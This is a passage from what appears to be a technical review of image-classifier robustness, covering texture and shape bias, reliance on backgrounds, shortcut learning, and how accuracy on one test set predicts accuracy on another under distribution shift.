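The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on line drawings of edges, which contain little or no texture. Geirhos and colleagues gave these results less weight, because unfamiliarity alone might make a network trained on photographs fail on any line drawing. They used cue-conflict images to avoid this problem, since those look more like photographs.

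### Training on photographs that look like paintings

To find out whether the low shape bias came from the networks' design or their training data, the group repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Because the style is unrelated to the class, texture no longer helps to predict the label. They used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the test pictures, so that a network couldn't do well just by adapting to one program's output.

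A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Both had the same architecture, so a convolutional network can learn to use shape, and the lower shape bias must have come largely from the training images.

Texture may be enough to label most ImageNet pictures correctly, and if so, training does little to make a network learn outlines. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that classify small squares of a picture separately and add up the results, without using the squares' arrangement. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The same kind of network, trained and tested on the repainted version, reached only 10.0%.

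The subtitle of the paper adds that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", which its results support only in part.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Score for finding objects in Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then more ImageNet | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The network trained only on repainted pictures lost 16 points on ImageNet and gained nothing on Pascal VOC. The best network in the table gained 0.6 points on ImageNet after longer training on twice as many pictures. Training on both the original and the repainted pictures improved robustness more than accuracy, cutting the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3 on a benchmark of 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and artificial snow. Neither training set contained pictures damaged in these ways.

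It's less clear that its shape bias made the network more robust, because repainting also makes the training pictures more varied, which might help by itself. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They note that other researchers had already found a training method that raised shape bias without improving resistance to damaged pictures. In their own comparison, the networks with more shape bias had lower average accuracy on three versions of the ImageNet test: the original set, the relabelled set of Beyer and colleagues, and ImageNetV2. Shape bias is therefore a poor guide to which network will do better on new photographs, though the correlation doesn't prove that shape bias lowers accuracy.

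### Removing one feature at a time

In September 2025, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged both the method and the conclusion of the cue-conflict experiment. They made three criticisms of its design:

- The "textures" contained more than texture. Some were pictures of many bottles or chairs side by side, so they also showed pieces of outline and colour.
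- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from all over the picture would receive more evidence for the texture's class.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have led them to match outlines.

All three are reasonable, though the icons can hardly explain a gap between 96% and 22%. The extra area covered by texture is a more serious problem, because it means the 22% shape bias partly reflects how the pictures were made.

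Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time, instead of putting features in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted smaller parts, which they call local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from a list of names instead of icons.

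Each score below is a viewer's accuracy on the altered images divided by the same viewer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs, which was between 85% and 97%. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other, instead of sliding small filters across the picture. The CLIP model is also a transformer.

| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
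|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, but only 28% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind depend mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test had made this look like a texture bias. With modern training, the same design kept 62% after the same shuffle, so the weakness isn't inherent to the design.

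### Why the two methods disagree

A cue-conflict image shows which feature determines a network's answer when two features point to different classes, while removing a feature shows whether the network can do without it. Suppose a network can identify a zebra from either its stripes or its outline. It will still recognize the zebra if only one of them is removed. But it may classify a truck with zebra stripes as a zebra every time. The cue-conflict test would then show a strong texture bias, even though the removal test showed no reliance on texture.

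The two groups also use "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture full of bottles as a bottle texture because its statistics are much the same everywhere, while Burgert and colleagues would count the curve of each bottle as local shape. The pictures in both experiments are 224 pixels wide, so the squares are about 75 pixels across in the 3 by 3 grid and 37 in the 6 by 6 grid. The basic ResNet-50 did fairly well with the larger pieces but badly with the smaller ones, which suggests that it needs details somewhere between these sizes. That fits "local shape", but it is very different from recognising an animal by its whole outline.

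The edits also weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. This difference partly explains why accuracy fell more after shuffling.

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) also removed one feature at a time but got nearly the opposite result. They weakened texture much more thoroughly, by repeatedly spreading colour along edges but mostly not across them. To remove shape, they divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same picture. A ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, scored 98.9% on the original pictures, 32.6% without texture and 84.8% without shape.

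Those cells have about the same average area as the squares in a 6 by 6 grid, yet the ResNet-101 did well on them, while the basic ResNet-50 did badly on the shuffled squares. The networks and photographs also differ, but the way of cutting clearly matters. Heinert and colleagues also shuffled pieces cut along an 8 by 8 grid of squares and along a grid of diamonds of similar size. The models averaged 68.8% on the squares and 34.3% on the diamonds. Both kinds of shuffling break up the object about equally, so much of the difference must have another cause, probably the new edges that the cuts create.

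The figures of 28% after shuffling and 33% after removing texture therefore depend on the kind and strength of the edit, and neither is a fixed property of a network. The order of the models is more stable. Heinert and colleagues ranked 43 models by their own measure of shape bias, and the order was close to that from the cue-conflict images, with a rank correlation of 0.905 (1 would mean the same order).

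The 2025 challenge weakened the claim that convolutional networks rely on texture and ignore shape, but its results still show a difference from people. When texture was smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. People also lost less than this network after both kinds of shuffling and when colour was removed, so the test mostly shows that people cope better with any missing feature. The safest conclusion is that the older networks depended heavily on small details, including surface patterns and parts of outlines, and made less use of the overall arrangement than people do.

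### Transformers and models trained on captions

Newer models rely less on texture, but how closely they match people depends on the test. The scores below are from Heinert and colleagues, except the human shape bias, which is from the original cue-conflict experiment.

| Model | Accuracy without texture | Accuracy without shape | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 22.8% | 77.4% | 12.4% |
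| ResNet-101 | 32.6% | 84.8% | 18.1% |
| ConvNeXt L | 83.8% | 96.9% | 34.8% |
| ViT B16 | 69.9% | 93.1% | 45.5% |
| EVA-02 L | 92.1% | 98.8% | 54.2% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-101 | 60.5% | 77.6% | 24.6% |
| CLIP with a transformer | 79.9% | 75.8% | 56.4% |
| People | | | 95.9% |

The two CLIP models learned from captioned pictures in the same way, but the one built on a transformer had more than twice the shape bias of the one built on a convolutional network. Training on captions is therefore not enough by itself to produce a high shape bias. Using a transformer is not enough either, since Swin B, another transformer, scored only 32.1%.

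The CLIP model in Burgert and colleagues' study stayed within three points of people under every edit that removed a single feature. On cue-conflict images, the best model in the table is still about 40 points behind people. It seems that CLIP can do nearly as well as people when texture is removed, but that texture still often determines its answer when it conflicts with shape.

For models that accept written questions, the wording also affects the result. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), researchers asked such models to name either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Asking about texture lowered the shape bias, while asking about shape often gave about the same answers as a neutral question. Prompts written by an automatic search lowered the shape bias further, though the search had used the test images themselves. The researchers concluded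 that wording alone does not fundamentally change which feature a model relies on. Reports of a model's shape bias, like reports of its ImageNet score, should therefore include the question used.

### Old objects on new backgrounds

Backgrounds are easier to separate from objects than textures are, because an object and its background occupy different pixels. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect, fish and vehicle, with 450 test pictures in each. They used ImageNet's bounding boxes and a program that traces outlines to separate the objects from their backgrounds, then made several altered versions of the pictures.

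In one version, they replaced the object with a repeated strip of the scenery around it. They avoided programs that learn to fill gaps realistically, because such a program might fill a gap on a flower with an insect. In two others, they pasted the object onto the background of a different picture, either from the same class or from a random one. The same-class version serves as a control. The cut-out objects have the same rough edges in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them shows the effect of the background's class.

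| Test pictures | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Random guessing among the nine classes would score 11.1%. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, moving an object to another picture of the same class lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, and changing the class of the background lowered it by another 6.0. Without the same-class control, the wrong background would have seemed responsible for the whole drop of about 20 points. Across all the networks tested, changing the background's class lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes.

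The two networks in the table did about equally well on random backgrounds. The one trained on nine classes lost more accuracy because it had gained more from a matching background. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain this difference by the number of classes or the amount of training data, but neither accounted for much of it.

Networks trained only on backgrounds reached 40% to 50% accuracy, including on the original pictures. Some of this accuracy comes from cues other than scenery, because covering an object leaves a patch whose size can be a clue to the class. A network trained only on cut-out objects still scored about 23% on the background pictures.

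Two of the paper's other figures are less alarming than they sound. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. They searched for the worst background for each object, so the figure shows that such errors are possible but doesn't estimate how often they occur. They also report that one network needed the background to classify about 35% of the test pictures correctly. That share includes every picture that the network classified correctly in its original form but got wrong on a random background, and the cutting and pasting itself would have caused some of those errors.

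More accurate networks were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but they were also less easily misled by a background that didn't match the object. Progress on ImageNet had therefore not come only from learning more about backgrounds.

### Backgrounds and newer models

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, extended the test to 35 models, including transformers and CLIP, and kept ImageNet's separate classes instead of merging them into nine. They made 1,137 backgrounds by removing objects from photographs and filling the gaps with a learned program, under human supervision. Xiao and colleagues had avoided this kind of program, and a filled gap could still contain hints of the missing object.

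Six representative models named the missing object correctly in 13.3% of these empty scenes on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, roughly nine times as many as chance would produce. Accuracy on objects placed against plain backgrounds was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs.

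They then pasted objects into scenes increasingly unlike the objects' usual surroundings. They counted the background of one class as close to another class if ten trained classifiers represented the two classes with similar numbers. From the closest backgrounds to the most distant, top-1 accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points, and it fell for all 35 models. CLIP's accuracy also fell, so learning from captions had not made it independent of the background.

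The steady decline depends partly on how the group measured distance. It also appeared when the distances came from several models trained without ImageNet's labels, but not when they came from WordNet or from CLIP's representations of the class names. The decline is also an average over many scenes. As the mismatch grew, natural scenes mostly interfered with recognition, while some scenes of human surroundings had the opposite effect.

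Bersch and colleagues found that one transformer misclassified some pictures even though many patches indicated the right object, because the final answer did not combine those patches properly. A rule that gave more weight to this local evidence raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop it. In those cases at least, the model had detected the object, but the competing background still changed the answer.

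### The shortcut-learning account

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) proposed that reliance on textures and backgrounds is the same kind of failure as many others, such as classifiers' use of hospital markers on X-rays. Of all the rules a network could learn for a task, some fit the training data, some of those also work on new test data from the same source, and some of those still work when the data changes in ways that people expect the rule to handle. A shortcut is a rule that works on the ordinary test data but fails on the changed data.

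They demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned positions. A rule based on shape would have passed the ordinary test equally well, and so would one that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

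The shortcut account explains how a network can score well on ImageNet and still fail on altered pictures. It also predicts that more data from the same source won't remove a shortcut if the misleading pattern is still there. But it is weaker as an explanation of a particular drop in accuracy. Almost any rule fails on some changed data, so whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which changes people think it should handle. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* says that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Calling a failure a shortcut also doesn't explain it unless an experiment identifies the feature that the network used.

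### When using the background is an error

A background is real evidence about an object, since grass makes a cow more likely and a camel less likely. People use this evidence too. The same paper notes that they recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but are much less affected than networks when those surroundings are missing.

Probability theory shows how much weight the background should get. Let $x$ be the look of the animal and $b$ the background. If the look depends only on the species, then

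$$\frac{P(\text{cow} \mid x, b)}{P(\text{camel} \mid x, b)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{cow})}{P(x \mid \text{camel})} \times \frac{P(\text{cow} \mid b)}{P(\text{camel} \mid b)}$$

Suppose 95% of the cows and camels standing on grass in a photo library are cows. A blurred photograph shows one of these animals on grass, and its appearance is nine times as likely if it is a camel as if it is a cow. The odds in favour of a cow are 1/9 × 95/5, or about 2.1 to 1, so "cow" is the better answer and will be right about 68% of the time.

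Now suppose the same classifier is used on a green farm where half the animals are camels. The odds now favour a camel by 9 to 1, so "cow" will usually be wrong. The classifier used the evidence in the library well, but grass is no longer evidence of a cow on the farm.

A classifier can also give the background too much weight on photographs from the library itself. If the photograph is sharp and the animal's appearance is 1,000 times as likely for a camel as for a cow, the odds are about 53 to 1 in favour of a camel despite the grass. A classifier that still answers "cow" is wrong by any standard. Reporting a cow in a field with no animal in it is also a mistake if the task is to say what is there.

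This makes the background-swap results harder to interpret. In the version with random backgrounds, the background gives no information about the object, but a network trained on ordinary photographs has learned to treat it as evidence. Even an ideal classifier for ordinary photographs would lose some accuracy there, so a drop of 6 points does not prove a fault. Xiao and colleagues argue that their networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise most ImageNet objects without a background. This inference is plausible, but they did not test people on the swapped pictures.

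A network trained on objects with random backgrounds was 17.3 points more accurate on such pictures than a normally trained one, but less accurate on the original photographs. Which training is better depends on where people will use the network. Using the background probably helps when sorting holiday photographs, but it may do more harm than good when recognising animals at new camera locations.

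Backgrounds can also cause errors by distracting networks, without serving as evidence for any class. In the dog-breed experiment by D'Amario and colleagues, blacking out the background helped networks learn from fewer pictures, while centring the dogs and making them the same size hardly mattered. Some of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar backgrounds may therefore come from distraction. But distraction can't explain why networks guess so many classes correctly from backgrounds alone, so backgrounds probably both distract networks and serve as evidence.

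Texture is also useful evidence, since an animal with elephant skin in an ordinary photograph is almost always an elephant. Relying on texture causes errors when it is missing or misleading, as in a sketch, a statue or a photograph taken in heavy rain. For some tasks, texture is the right feature to use. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended much more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs, which is expected when the classes include fields and housing estates.

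### How much of the drop on natural photographs this explains

Altered images show that a feature can change a network's prediction, but not how often it does so in unaltered photographs. The link between these results and the earlier test sets is also weaker than the shortcut account might suggest.

There is little reason to think that reliance on texture or backgrounds caused the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. Its photographs came from the same website as ImageNet's, through the same kind of search, so objects should have their usual surfaces and surroundings. Among Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks, those with a higher shape bias did not tend to be more accurate on the group of tests that includes ImageNetV2.

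ObjectNet is different because its makers deliberately varied the rooms. In Borji's experiment, cropping the images recovered about a quarter to a third of the published drop, which gives a rough idea of how much the background could matter. The background's own share could be smaller, because cropping did more than remove the background, or larger, because a rectangular box still contains some scenery. Bersch and colleagues measured a difference of 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant backgrounds, which also suggests a moderate effect, since a chair in a bathroom is a fairly mild mismatch.

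Reliance on texture is an even less likely explanation for the accuracy drop on ObjectNet. Its chairs and hammers have their normal surfaces, and turning a chair on its back changes its outline more than its texture. A network that relied entirely on texture should handle unusual poses better than one that relied on shape. No study discussed here has measured how much of the drop comes from texture.

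Texture bias should matter most where texture changes or disappears, as in drawings, paintings and toys. On natural photographs, even difficult ones, a low shape bias is not always a disadvantage. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested their networks on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. Only networks with a strong texture bias did noticeably better on it, and the best of them had a shape bias of 17%.

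## How scores on one test set predict scores on another

An engineer choosing between two networks mostly wants to know which will do better on new pictures. A network's score on the original ImageNet test set predicted its score on ImageNetV2 to within about a percentage point, even though every network scored lower on ImageNetV2. Several groups have since checked how general this is by running many models on two test sets and plotting one score against the other.

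### Thousands of models on pairs of test sets

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran 100,000 evaluations. They trained each model on data from one source, then measured its accuracy on held-out data from the same source and on data from another. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training pictures, to modern convolutional networks and transformers.

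They plotted the scores on the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $a$ is $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below $z$. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The scale spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%, which crowd together on an ordinary axis.

In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that a straight line through the points accounts for. R² would be 1 if every model were exactly on the line.

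| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-drawn household objects | The same objects in other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
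| Satellite pictures, 2002 to 2013 | Pictures from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap pictures, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap pictures, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating scores on the two test sets. Nearest-neighbour methods and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 also fell on a single line, although they work in very different ways.

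Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracies on two test sets differed a lot but predictably. Older theory gave little reason to expect this. Its guarantees limit how far a model's two accuracies can differ, based on how different the sources of the test sets are. If the sources differ a lot, the guarantees allow almost any pair of scores.

A high R² is less informative when the models vary widely in accuracy, because two models with nearly equal scores can still swap ranks. The R² of 0.536 for camera traps is too low for useful prediction. The line also can't be predicted from the original test set, so finding it requires collecting labelled pictures from the new source and testing several models on them.

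### Why the scores might form a line

Recht and colleagues proposed a simple model that produces such a line, but did not claim it was the true explanation. In the model, each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A classifier with skill $s$ labels an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, so it is right half the time when its skill equals the difficulty.

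$\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number $Z$ is below $s-\tau$, or equivalently that $Z + \tau$ is below $s$. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, and their variances add, so $Z+\tau$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 1$. The accuracy over the whole test set is therefore

$$a = P(Z + \tau < s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(a) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

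On the probit scale, accuracy rises in a straight line with skill. Given two test sets with difficulties $(\mu_1, \sigma_1)$ and $(\mu_2, \sigma_2)$, solving the first equation for $s$ and substituting it into the second gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_2) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_1) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the slope is 1 and every model's probit falls by the same amount.

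The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set fits this remarkably well. Subtracting 0.45 from each model's original probit gives the following predictions:

| Original accuracy | Probit | Probit minus 0.45 | Predicted new accuracy | Actual new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.4% | 2.14 | 1.69 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 93.5% | 1.51 | 1.06 | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| 88.5% | 1.20 | 0.75 | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| 85.6% | 1.06 | 0.61 | 73.0% | 73.1% |

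The same subtraction on the probit scale predicts the score on the second test set to within half a percentage point for all seven CIFAR-10 models in Recht and colleagues' main results. The best model lost 3 percentage points and the weakest lost 12 or 13, and Recht and colleagues concluded that robustness improves with accuracy. On the probit scale, however, all the models lost about the same amount. The best model may have lost fewer percentage points only because fewer pictures were near the limit of its ability.

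The scale also affects the comparison on ImageNetV2. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 percentage points on the original test set to 28.2 on the new one, but in probits it shrank from 0.79 to 0.74. The claim that later models kept their whole lead is therefore true in percentage points but slightly too strong in probits, though the models rank in the same order on both scales.

Miller and colleagues derived a similar line from different assumptions. In their model, two classes form two round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. The shift changes the clouds' size and separation and moves their centres in a random direction. A random direction in such a space is nearly at right angles to almost any other direction, so the move hardly affects any particular classifier. Since both models lead to a line, a good fit doesn't show which of them is correct.

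Both models make a strong assumption about how classifiers fail. The first assumes that a single number measures how hard an image is for every classifier. The second assumes that the random part of the shift is unrelated to the features the classifiers use. Neither assumption holds if only some classifiers rely on the background and the shift changes it.

### Shifts that produce no line

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study was Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. The models classified each image by whether it contained tumour tissue, and the new images came from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that scored 95% on images from the original hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on images from the new one. The spread remained after the researchers averaged each model's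 results over ten training runs.

The hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and models with equal original scores may depend on the stain to very different degrees. Miller and colleagues also suspected that the test images were too similar, since many came from the same slides. When they imitated this with CIFAR-10 by building a test set from many altered copies of a few pictures, the scores became more scattered.

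Artificial noise was another exception. When the group added independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, R² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together, R² rose to 0.93. This matches their theory's prediction that the line should hold when a shift scales up the variation already in the data and fail when it adds a different kind. How strange a shift looks to a person is a poor guide to whether the line will hold. Artificial fog changes a picture at least as visibly as noise does, but the fog results formed an almost perfect line.

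### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Because better ImageNet models usually do better on shifted test sets too, a new training method can appear to make a network more robust when it has only made it more accurate. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues separated the two with a measure called effective robustness. It is a model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its original score:

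$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary models, on a scale much like the probit. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. As an illustration, the ImageNetV2 line in percentage points (1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2) predicts 68.6% for the first model and 79.7% for the second, so their effective robustness is +6.4 and −3.7 points. The first model's higher effective robustness is a reason for researchers to study its training, but the second is still one point more accurate on the new pictures, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants to classify them.

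The group also reported relative robustness, which is how much a method changes the same model's accuracy under the shift, to avoid rewarding methods that just lower a model's original score. They then tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these, 86 had special training or design meant to make them robust, such as altered training pictures.

Most of these methods gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning new, unedited pictures. Success against artificial changes such as blur or noise predicted success on natural shifts weakly at best. Adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny pixel changes designed to fool the network, was a partial exception. On a test that takes a model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their relative robustness was −8.5 points, so the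 ResNet-50 networks among them would have done better on the same test without the training.

Training on more data helped slightly in several cases. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the largest gains in effective robustness were 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs. A network trained on 300 million of Google's pictures had an effective robustness of −0.2 points, so more data was not enough by itself. The most reliable way to raise accuracy on shifted photographs in 2020 was therefore to raise accuracy on ordinary ones.

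### CLIP and the pictures it learned from

CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, was the first model to clearly break this pattern. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP lost only 6. A CLIP model that scores 76% on ImageNet, for example, would score about 70% on ImageNetV2, while the line predicts about 64%.

CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that the cause of its robustness was unclear. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training pictures, their variety, the captions, the written prompts used to name classes, and the training objective, which rewards matching each picture to its caption.

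To test whether captions improve robustness, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained some networks on the photographs with this text as captions, as CLIP does, and others with ordinary class labels. The caption-trained models roughly followed the same line as standard ImageNet models, so learning from language had not made them more robust.

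In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed the language model but kept the varied pictures. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without any text, then labeled a picture with an ImageNet class if its caption contained the class's name. This crude method performed about as well as CLIP's training on the same collection. They concluded that variety in the training pictures caused nearly all of CLIP's robustness. The captions helped indirectly, by letting CLIP's makers use varied pictures without paying anyone to label them.

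The weakness of the caption experiment is that its best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, far below the leading CLIP models, and language might help more at a larger scale. But the two experiments agree, and Taori's group and Miller's had already shown that training on random subsets of a training set leaves effective robustness unchanged, which suggests that the number of pictures is not the cause.

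It is also unclear whether CLIP copes better with unfamiliar pictures or has seen more kinds of picture. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets of the ImageNet era had styles absent from the training data, while web-scale collections cover so many styles that they may already include the test's. Sketches are a distribution shift for a network trained only on photographs, but not for one trained on thousands of sketches as well. CLIP's higher accuracy is just as useful to someone with sketches to classify, but it is weaker evidence of how CLIP would do on kinds of picture missing from its training data.

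Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and ran them, without further training, on the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, so that neither set came from the training source. Accuracy was still lower on the rebuilt set, but the drop was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop seems to come from training on the same source as the original test, and part from the new pictures being harder for current methods.

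### When higher accuracy predicts lower accuracy

In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues built cases in which the models with the best original scores did worst on shifted data. They labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below 5, gave each digit a colour that partly predicted its label, and made some of the training labels wrong. They trained networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and then tested them on digits whose colour was less informative. Networks with higher original accuracy tended to have higher shifted accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower shifted accuracy when many were.

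The group repeated this with satellite pictures, using more than 400 models. They made the region of the world a clue to the label and corrupted each label with probability one half. The relationship between scores reversed again, but only in networks that had memorised all the wrong labels. It stayed positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had memorised everything.

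The object in a mislabelled picture indicates the correct label, so a network that memorises the wrong one has to use irrelevant details that happen to set that picture apart. Relying on these details may do little harm on more data from the same source, but a distribution shift can change many of them at once.

Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. Suppose the classifier uses $k$ irrelevant features with weights of size 1, and the shift pushes its score toward the wrong answer by an average of $\gamma$ per feature, with random variation of size 1. If a correct answer has a margin of at most $C$, and the total push $\gamma k$ exceeds it, then

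$$P(\text{error after the shift}) \;\geq\; 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\gamma k - C)^2}{2k}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $C = 5$, the probability of an error is at least 68% for 100 irrelevant features and 99.9% for 400. The push grows in proportion to $k$, while the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. More data can therefore make things worse, because at a fixed rate of wrong labels, a larger dataset has more of them to memorise.

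The result depends heavily on the assumption that the shift pushes against the weights. If the two were unrelated, most of the pushes would cancel, $\gamma$ would shrink as $k$ grew, and the bound would stop rising. Sanyal and colleagues answer that exact cancellation is unlikely and that a slight misalignment is enough. However, their image experiments show only that the line can reverse, not that it often does, because the reversal required both a deliberately planted shortcut and a large share of wrong labels. ImageNet also has many wrong labels, but its models still follow an upward line on ImageNetV2, where objects keep their usual surroundings.

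In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests could detect a reversal. If a shortcut raises accuracy on the original data and lowers it on the new data, the models that use it most should score higher on the first and lower on the second. An upward line would then suggest that the shortcut still works on the new data. They worked out when a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts and audited the leading datasets. Most showed an upward line, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing whether a model avoids shortcuts.

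The lines may also slope upward because harmful shortcuts are rare in practice and the datasets reflect this correctly. We can't tell from the lines alone which explanation is right. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend data from events known to have broken an old pattern, such as a pandemic, and results on such data would be better evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

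An upward line can also hide a reversal in part of a test set. Suppose 70% of the new pictures are ordinary and 30% have misleading backgrounds:

| | Ordinary pictures (70%) | Misleading backgrounds (30%) | All new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 57.0% |
| Model B | 80% | 35% | 66.5% |

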